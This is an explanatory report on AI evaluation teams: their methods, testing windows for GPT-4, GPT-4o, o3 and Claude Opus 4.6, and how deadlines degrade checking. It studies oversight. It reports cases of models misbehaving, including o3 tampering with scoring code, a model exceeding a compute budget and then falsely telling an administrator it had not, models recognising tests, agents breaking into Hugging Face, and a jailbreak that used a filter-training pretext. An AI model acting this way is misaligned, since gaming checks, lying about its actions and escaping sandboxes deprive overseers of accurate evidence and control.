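# Time pressure, absent managers and unclear responsibility in AI evaluation teams

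## What does evaluating an AI model involve, and who does it?

An evaluation of an AI model is a planned test of what the model can do or tends to do. The results inform a decision about the model, usually whether to release it and with what safeguards. Frontier developers (the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. Outsiders also test models. For example, OpenAI has let independent groups try early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

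Most AI evaluation teams are small, and someone else sets the launch date. Time pressure, unclear responsibility or a manager who doesn't respond could undermine their work, but it is hard to establish how often this happens because hardly anyone has studied these teams directly.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation might test whether a model could break into a computer network on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran such a test in July 2026, and OpenAI later described it because the test included one of its models.

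An evaluation starts with a written risk model, which describes how an ability could lead to real harm and in whose hands. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains how this affects the design of tests. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's. If models do well in one branch of hacking and badly in another, a poor score in one branch does not show that they are weak in the rest. The institute also wants to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, though it presents this as a goal rather than an established practice. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports similar advice from Anthropic's researchers in November 2026, who want every evaluation to begin with a clearly defined question about the behaviour being tested.

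Evaluators next prepare the tasks and the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the model works. UK AISI's July test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to compromise three connected simulated environments to find a hidden piece of text (the flag) inside a target system. The instructions listed the networks the model could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. UK AISI turned on live internet access, so that the model could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Both choices made the test more realistic, but internet access also gave the model a way to reach systems outside the sandbox. The institute found 19 events that went beyond the scope of the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models.

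The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, give the model extra training, work around its safeguards and build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and retry after errors. A model that fails because nobody found the right prompt looks just like a model that cannot do the task. UK AISI says it is far from claiming that it gets as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. Testers overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

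Test runs take longer the deeper the testers go. UK AISI outlined three tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Standard tests add hand-made elicitation and some expert probing, and take one to two weeks. The most intensive tier, which includes full expert attacks on the model and sometimes trials of how much it helps human volunteers, can take several weeks. A worrying result at one tier triggers the next. The weakness of this design is that a light test can miss something, and the institute lists that as an open scientific question.

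Testers then grade the output. Some tasks have a clear pass or fail, such as whether the model found the flag. For open-ended answers, testers use human experts or a second AI model with a marking scheme, and the second model makes mistakes. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models. In one scenario, where the tester tries to persuade a model to drop its safeguards, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models performed about as well as its own o3 once it accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

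Testers catch such things by reading transcripts. A transcript records what the model did and sometimes includes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the chain of thought helps testers tell a refusal from a real lack of ability. It can also expose sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it has detected a test.

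An evaluation ends with a write-up and a decision. Developers summarise many results in a system card, the report they publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The evaluator seldom makes the final decision. When testing began, the trade association techUK (2024) explained that UK AISI is not a regulator and offers its results as early warnings, not as certification that a model is safe.

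### Why a late model costs the testers days

A good deal of this can happen before the model exists in its final form. UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it connects to the model. It leaves open only what it cannot know yet, such as the final prompts and settings. Applied to the whole sequence, the division looks roughly like this:

| Step | Possible beforehand | Must wait for the final checkpoint |
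|---|---|---|
| Question and thresholds | All of it | Nothing |
| Tasks, sandbox, comparison scores | Nearly all, with older models for rehearsal | Repairs, if the tasks prove too easy |
| Elicitation | The plan; first attempts on an early checkpoint | Final prompts, tools and settings |
| Runs | Rehearsals | The runs that count |
| Grading | Marking scheme; checks of the AI grader against experts | The scores |
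| Transcripts | Practice on early runs | Reading the real ones |
| Write-up | A draft without results | Results, quality checks, the developer's review |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Teams can test one for hacking and biology at the same time if they have enough people and computing power, but the steps within each subject mostly have to happen in order. For example, a test run has to happen before anyone can read its transcript. Outside testers may not be able to test even different subjects at the same time. They often share a single connection with a cap on its use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

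Suppose a developer promises testers the final checkpoint 15 working days before launch. The write-up and its checks take five days, which leaves ten for elicitation, runs and reading. If training overruns by six days and the launch date does not move, the testers have only four days for that work. The overall window has shrunk by 40 per cent, but testing time has shrunk by 60 per cent because the write-up and its checks still take five days.

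Evaluators who are short of time usually start on an earlier checkpoint, so some of their results describe a slightly different model from the one released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such stand-ins, but says it is an open question how similar they need to be to the final model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a great deal in the last 20 working days before launch.

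### Who does the testing

Much AI evaluation happens inside the companies that develop the models, where in-house teams have the longest access to them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, developers use and test their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

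The third-party evaluators are mostly small nonprofits. METR, the best known, measures how well models work autonomously and reviews developers' risk assessments. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model covertly working against its developer), and SecureBio covers biology. Evaluators sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it ran the expensive experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method over several weeks.

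The UK and US governments have their own testers, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The two jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, during a "limited period" of access, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

In late 2026, AI companies began working more closely with outside evaluators by embedding them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four assessors in November, including Apollo,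 which gets a team of six for four months, and Transluce, which gets six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged them well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

### Access by permission

Nearly all of this outside testing has depended on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes even the agreements with government institutes as voluntary. The White House accord that the large developers signed in September 2026 did not change this dependence on consent, though some laws and codes have begun to.

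An evaluator who cannot demand access has to bargain for it with the company being evaluated. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. He thinks this is why testing windows are short and connections are limited. Evaluators also have to bargain over publication. OpenAI's own contract excerpts require assessors to get written approval before they publish research. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports in early October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

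This weakness affects some evaluators more than others. In May 2026 METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR kept working with Anthropic after this public criticism. Five months later Anthropic gave it the deepest access of any outside evaluator it works with, and Anthropic says that it cannot veto METR's findings. But METR has large donors and takes no payment for risk assessments. An evaluator that is new to Anthropic needs the company's approval to publish, and one that depends on fees has more to lose by criticizing a client.

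### Three pressures, and what accountability means

Three conditions can press on these teams, and they are easy to run together because they often arrive together.

A vague mandate is an assignment that leaves open what the evaluation must establish, how much authority the team has, or how the work will be judged. An example is "Check that the model is safe before launch." A vague mandate creates role ambiguity in the people who receive it.

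An unavailable manager has the authority to make a decision but can't be reached in time. This can happen even when responsibilities are clear. For example, a tester may know that a model has left its sandbox and know who can stop the run, but be unable to reach that person because they are on a plane.

Perpetual urgency means that one rush follows another, with no time in between to repair tools, rest or work out what went wrong.

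A short fixed deadline is unpleasant, but a team can plan around it. With ten working days, testers can choose standard tests, drop a study that would take several weeks, and say in the report that they dropped it. Planning is harder with an open-ended deadline, when the team must finish as soon as possible or by a date that keeps moving. It then makes sense each day to choose work that can be finished that day. If a launch is delayed four times by a week, the team may spend the month on light tests, even though that was enough time for an intensive one.

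Accountability is narrower than responsibility for a task. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition has four parts: who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. In METR's review of the risk report, Anthropic answers to METR and the public for the reasoning in the report, and the consequence is embarrassment. Bovens allowed for informal consequences, so this is accountability, though a weak form of it. Inside a company, more of these parts can be missing. For example, an engineer may be responsible for running a test while nobody is accountable for acting on the result.

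### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Company incident reports are the best source on what happened inside an AI team because the companies had the logs. Companies also had reasons to be selective about what they included, so a report is much more credible when outsiders have seen the records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR (2026) states that OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to the conclusions. However, the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, which might have shown how people handled the incident.

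Named testimony ranks next because the witness has a reputation at stake and others can contradict the account. OpenAI did so when Mikita Balesni, a researcher it had dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outside evaluators. Anonymous press accounts rank below that because readers cannot weigh the source's motives, but they are more credible when a document supports them. For example, OpenAI's published contract terms make the Reuters account of the fight over publication easier to believe.

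Studies from other fields contain no evidence about what happened in AI companies, but they provide the strongest evidence about cause and effect. An experiment that rushes one group of inspectors and not another can show that rushing caused the misses, which no incident report can do.

Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found no controlled or ethnographic study of a frontier AI evaluation team (an ethnography is research by someone who spends long periods among the people studied). One may still exist in a management journal or unpublished inside a company. The gap fits a wider pattern, since only about 1 per cent of the 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 counted in *Whose Safety?* (2026) study people.

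Several studies come close to this topic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, carried out on its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows one team from the inside, but the team was building an educational product. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, in firms from start-ups to the Fortune 500. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on responsible-AI staff, comes closest on time pressure. In some of the studies it covers, practitioners said that unreasonable time limits had restricted them to surface-level checks when they could have gone deeper. However, they were checking for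 bias, and the evidence is their own account of how time pressure affected their work.

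## How much time have evaluators been given, and what followed?

People who test frontier models also complain about time limits, and for a few models the length of the testing window is public. The windows range from about six months, which was OpenAI's whole testing period for GPT-4, to three working days, which one outside institute spent testing Claude Opus 4.6 for one kind of risk. Other people tested Opus 4.6 in other ways, so the two figures can't be used to measure how fast testing time has shrunk.

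### From six months to one week

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, an account that The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble* repeats.

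A one-week test might well have missed those capabilities. But evaluators probably had few ready-made tests for a model like GPT-4, and they must have spent some of the two months working out what to try. A team that already had the tasks and tools could have found the capabilities sooner.

Evaluators had about a week to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on which catastrophic risks it tests for and what it does when a model scores too high. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

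A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a milder account of the same week. He had seen in April that time would be tight, and had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch. It had human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, though he called the timing "squeezed" and did not want to repeat it.

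This is sensible planning, and it covers most of what a team can do before the final checkpoint exists, but it could not add time to analyse the results. The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores and advises the leadership, that it would have little time for this analysis.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported a harsher version for Fortune. One of their sources said the teams had nine days, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked, despite objections from the commercial side. This time she told them the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference, where it expected Google to preview a similar model. The Wall Street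 Journal had published parts of this account earlier, and Fortune confirmed them with several of its own sources.

The two accounts differ on whether the testers finished. Fortune's source said that some of the work was still incomplete or unverified at launch, and that the safety team had given only a preliminary judgement that the model was safe. According to the same source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", but the researcher told colleagues it might be "high", a level at which the company had said it would not release a model.

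OpenAI rejected this. It told Fortune that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. It promised to allow more time in future.

Four months later there was a similar dispute over o1. A source told Kahn and colleagues that many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to release it quickly to impress investors. The post-training team, which makes a trained model's answers more helpful and safer, was still refining o1 after its release. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the release showed rigorous evaluation. Fortune does not report how many days evaluators had to test o1. METR, which tested o1-preview and o1-mini, found them no more capable than the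 best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", meaning it could not be sure how much more they could do than its tests had shown.

### o3 and the argument over checkpoints

By April 2025, the complaints covered more than one launch. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people told the Financial Times OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. Some had less than a week. "It's reckless," said a current tester, whom City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also quotes.

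The newspaper's sources were unhappy with the depth of the testing as well as its speed. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially trained versions of its models. For example, testers can give a model extra training on biology and then see how much it could help someone make a weapon. This takes custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such testing only for older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that the one such result in the o3-mini safety report is for GPT-4o.

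A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it later released. The company answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

Evidence from another company suggests that this needs checking each time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on many checkpoints from the model's training. Some did better on biological and chemical weapons, others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted the highest score any checkpoint achieved. This does not refute OpenAI's claim, because checkpoints from the last few days before release should differ much less than those from across a whole training run. Taking the highest score is a reasonable way to use early checkpoints to measure what a model can do, but it helps less with bad behaviour, which might appear only in the final version.

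METR had longer with o3 than most evaluators. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* says METR worked for 15 days, on earlier checkpoints. Another article in The Decoder says three weeks, which is consistent if the 15 days were working days. METR still called this "a relatively short time" in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had used only simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

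Even so, METR caught o3 trying to get a high score without doing the task properly in roughly 1 per cent of all attempts. The rate was much higher on some tasks. In one, the model had to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheats as zero.

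Apollo Research found deception in the same round of tests. It gave a model a budget of 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When a simulated administrator asked about the change, the model replied that it had stayed within the original budget.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the outside testers of 2026

The complaints about OpenAI came mostly from anonymous staff, but Anthropic described time pressure in its own system card in February 2026. Its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure".

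Anthropic warned that a model working against its developer could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that people in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed that its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals.

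That second reason is partly circular, because the model had helped repair some of the tools that produced the evidence. Outside testing could have made up for this, but it was brief.

UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, about as long as a light, automated test takes on the institute's own scale. It tested for one danger, sabotage of AI safety research, and found no instance. It also asked the model which of two conversations came from a test rather than real use. Opus 4.6 answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 62 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI listed this among the limits of its findings, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it.

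Apollo received one checkpoint of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Because the model so often commented that it was being tested, Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a statement that Apollo's work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February, within two weeks of Apollo's first access.

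UK AISI, by contrast, saw the model mention evaluation in 2.3 per cent of interactions. The two groups used different scenarios, and neither had enough time to find out why their results differed so much.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but called for independent evaluators "with real authority". The time pressure continued with Opus 4.7. Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of the alignment assessment, and the resulting critique noted that staff had assembled the assessment under time pressure. Anthropic broadly agreed with the critique, according to All Things How.

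In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Their connections were shared and capped, so they could not run large tests in the days they had. Axios does not name the developers or models, so readers cannot compare these complaints with a particular system card.

| Model | Testing time | Who reports it | Shortened or skipped | What came to light | Developer's reply |
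|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | About six months | Financial Times, through The Decoder | Nothing specific | Some dangerous capabilities, two months into testing | None |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week or nine days | Washington Post, through the Sun Journal; Kahn and colleagues | Time for analysis; on one account, some of the tests | A possible "high" score for persuasion, after launch | The tests were sufficient and the later score was a flaw of method |
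| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers, 15 days for METR | Financial Times, through City AM; OpenAI | Tests on specially trained versions; thorough elicitation | Cheating in about 1 per cent of attempts, before launch | Automation saves time and checkpoints closely match final models |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Three working days for UK AISI, under two weeks for Apollo | Anthropic | The new experiments that Apollo thought necessary | Frequent signs that the model recognised tests, before launch | Using the model to debug its own tests was not a significant risk |

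### Does automation make up for lost time?

OpenAI's main defence in 2025 was that automated testing had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for steps such as extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

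A shorter evaluation window can now contain more tests than a longer one did in 2023. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on a set of 89 computer tasks 15 times each, for a total of 1,335 attempts, which is more than any human team could supervise by hand in a few days. Anthropic also called its safety evaluation of the model the most comprehensive it had attempted, although its staff were short of time.

Automation speeds up running and scoring tests much more than it speeds up deciding what the results mean. Anthropic used automated audits to produce and score conversations with Opus 4.6, and staff then read the ones that scored highly for misuse. They found that people could often trick the model into writing hateful posts by telling it the text would help train a hate-speech filter. Staff still had to read the conversations to see how the trick worked.

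Old tests also become less useful as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when given 30 tries at each. Anthropic said its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress. Its tests of autonomous research had a similar problem, because the model had roughly reached the thresholds meant to rule out a higher risk level. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools then available or soon to come, though some thought it could with powerful enough scaffolding.

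Replacing worn-out tests takes money as well as time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

The efficiency argument is weakest for outside evaluators. A developer's own staff can run thousands of automated tests overnight if they have the computing power, but outsiders who share a capped connection may have to wait their turn even with the same software.

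### Launches that moved

OpenAI's safety teams could sometimes get more time for testing, as Murati's earlier launch delays show. Companies can also delay only part of a product. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 but delayed its voice feature until the autumn for more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

We can learn little from delays like these about how often testing fails, because they happen only when testers get more time. When a team runs out of time before it finds a fault, the launch goes ahead and looks the same as a launch with no fault to find.

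### Would more time have found the fault?

Time clearly helped with GPT-4, since the capabilities became known during the testing period. The amount of time a well-prepared team would have needed is unknown.

More time to test GPT-4o would have been useful whichever account of its persuasiveness is right. If the model really was highly persuasive, a longer window could plausibly have caught this, since a researcher found it soon after launch. If the later tests were flawed, as OpenAI says, extra days would have let staff find the flaw and settle the question before launch. However, persuasion may be poorly suited to this kind of testing. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it is difficult to evaluate before release and harder to pin down than help with a biological or cyber attack. By the time of o3, persuasion was not among the three kinds of risk that OpenAI's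 framework tracked.

METR found cheating by o3 within its short evaluation window. Its staff first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found far more examples. Many attempts to cheat had failed, so they had not produced suspiciously high scores.

It is harder to say how much ability METR's simple scaffolds missed. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 show that the gain from a better scaffold or prompt can vary greatly. On one research task, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance compared with the standard one. On a well-known set of coding problems, a better prompt raised the score only from 80.8 to 81.4 per cent. Testers cannot know how much a better scaffold or prompt will help until they try it.

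The number of runs matters most when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, and each run is independent, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it misbehaves once in 100 runs, testers need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If it misbehaves once in 10,000, 300 runs give them only a 3 per cent chance, and they need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. At 100 runs a day, 300 runs take three days and 30,000 take 300 days. An extra week would hardly help testers find the rarer fault, but a connection that allowed 10,000 runs a day would. UK AISI raised this kind of problem when it warned that a model might sabotage research too rarely for its tests to show it.

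Apollo had a different difficulty with Opus 4.6. It needed time to design new experiments, because more runs of the same tests would have produced more conversations in which the model remarked on the test. Apollo could have done some of that work on earlier models, months before January.

Extra time doesn't help when testers are looking for the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, its testers were told to judge tone and style, but their instructions didn't explicitly mention flattery.

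A longer testing window before release also comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios reported that some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training. This would give them more time without delaying the launch, but they would be testing the model before anyone knew how well the sandbox could contain it.

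## What does a short deadline do to the quality of checking?

A short deadline affects some parts of an evaluation more than others. Evaluators still have to connect to the model, run something and write a report, so they tend to save time on work that a reader of the report won't notice is missing. Elicitation, repeat runs, reading transcripts and checking that the test works are especially likely to be cut. Some of these cuts make the results noisier, while others mostly make a model look safer than it is.

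### What a hurried team leaves out

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and METR suspected that its own brief tests of o3 had this effect. Testers who stop after three prompts may miss the one that works. More prompts may reveal further abilities, but they can't show that the model lacks one it has already demonstrated.

Cutting repeat runs makes it easier to miss rare behaviour, so the model looks safer. It also makes average scores less reliable, so they may be too high or too low. If a model solves a task half the time, 30 attempts will usually give a success rate between 32 and 68 per cent. With 300 attempts, the range narrows to 44 to 56 per cent.

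Leaving transcripts unread can also make a model's capability score too high or too low. An automatic grader may count a successful cheat as a success, which makes the model look more able than it is, or count a refusal or a crashed tool as a failure, which makes it look less able. When testers are looking for bad behaviour, though, they mostly undercount it, because the behaviour goes unrecorded if the grader doesn't flag the transcript and nobody reads it.

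A faulty test can produce almost any error. The scoring script may reject correct answers, or the model may be able to open a file that contains the answers. OpenAI blamed a flawed test for GPT-4o's high persuasion scores.

These errors probably don't cancel out, because people check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. METR, for example, began its search for cheating with o3's suspiciously high scores. A low score in launch week fits everyone's plans, so a team with two days left has little reason to recheck it. A hurried team is therefore likely to correct errors that make a model look dangerous and leave errors that make it look safe.

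### How many clean runs are enough?

Repeat runs are the easiest of the four to put a number on. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, a team that only has time for 30 runs has a 26 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour. It would need 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Once the model is public, a 1 per cent rate means 10,000 cases in every million conversations.

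| How often the model misbehaves | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs | In 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 run in 100 | 26% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The formula also works in reverse, which is more useful to someone reading a system card. Suppose testers report 30 runs and no misbehaviour. The chance that all 30 runs are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. At any higher rate, 30 clean runs would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so the result rules out higher rates at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. It doesn't rule out a model that misbehaves once in every 11 runs. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so 300 clean runs rule out rates above about 1 per cent.

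All of this assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run doesn't help predict the next. Runs of the same few tasks often aren't independent. Suppose a model misbehaves every time on one task in 100 and never on the others, so that its overall rate is still 1 per cent. Thirty runs on 30 randomly chosen tasks have a 26 per cent chance of exposing it. Ten runs on each of three randomly chosen tasks have only a 3 per cent chance, and so do 100 runs on each, even though the testers could then truthfully report 300 runs.

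Rerunning an old task is quick, while writing a new one can take days, so time pressure favours the runs that add the least information. A model that behaves better when it detects a test causes a worse problem, because clean test runs then give no upper bound on how often it misbehaves in real use.

The formula also assumes that readers and graders notice every case of misbehaviour. If they catch only half, 299 runs give a 78 per cent chance, instead of 95 per cent, of finding a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of runs.

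### Drug reviewers and patent examiners

Researchers in other fields have followed up on decisions made under time limits. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved shortly before its review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later.

The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter, a Harvard professor, acknowledged them in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine but said the FDA's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He corrected the data, added more recent cases and still found the link.

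Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that the FDA approved 88 drugs close to its deadlines between 1993 and 2005, and that 15 per cent of them later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The rate for the 226 other drugs was 5 per cent.

A threefold difference is large, but these percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result, so the FDA was right to care about individual mistakes.

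Another problem is that nobody chose at random which drugs would come up against a deadline, and better records wouldn't fix that. A drug with murky evidence probably takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be unfinished when the deadline approaches. It may also have been riskier from the start. Either rushed reviewing or the drugs themselves could therefore explain the higher rate.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, had a better way to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty. The US Patent Office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application, and fewer hours after a promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. Supervisors generally assign applications at random among examiners in the same field,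 so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases.

Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with their own earlier records, using more than 1.1 million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. As an examiner's hours fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower figure comes from an analysis that separately accounts for years of experience. Even that is a substantial change, since the average grant rate was 68 per cent. They estimated that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had the hours given to the lowest grade.

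Examiners' grant rates jumped after each promotion, which cut the time they had, and eventually drifted down again if they stayed at the same grade. This pattern makes more sense if examiners were gradually getting better at finding grounds for rejection than if they were simply becoming more lenient with age.

Examiners with less time also cut back on the slowest part of the work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to search earlier inventions and combine several of them. As examiners rose from the lowest grade to the highest, the share of their rejections based on obviousness fell by 5 percentage points. They also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted.

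The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Some inventors also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Among these inventions, those that the most senior US examiners approved were 7 percentage points less likely to get approval in both places than those that the most junior examiners approved.

Promotion to the top grades also brings less supervision, because examiners can then sign off on their own work. That could explain some of the increase in grant rates. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision didn't change. They also doubt that examiners who were merely slacking off would cut back most on the slowest kind of rejection. These are good arguments, but Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have informally relaxed their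 checks earlier.

The examiners mostly erred by granting patents they should have refused, because US law presumes that an application qualifies for a patent. An examiner who can't set out a reason to reject an application in the time available has to grant it. If the law required examiners to prove that every invention was new, a shortage of time would presumably have led to more rejections.

### Auditors who sign off early

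Auditors also work to time budgets, and an auditor who runs short of time can sign off on a step before finishing it. The file then looks the same as if the auditor had finished, so early sign-offs are hard to count from the records, unlike patent grants, which are all public.

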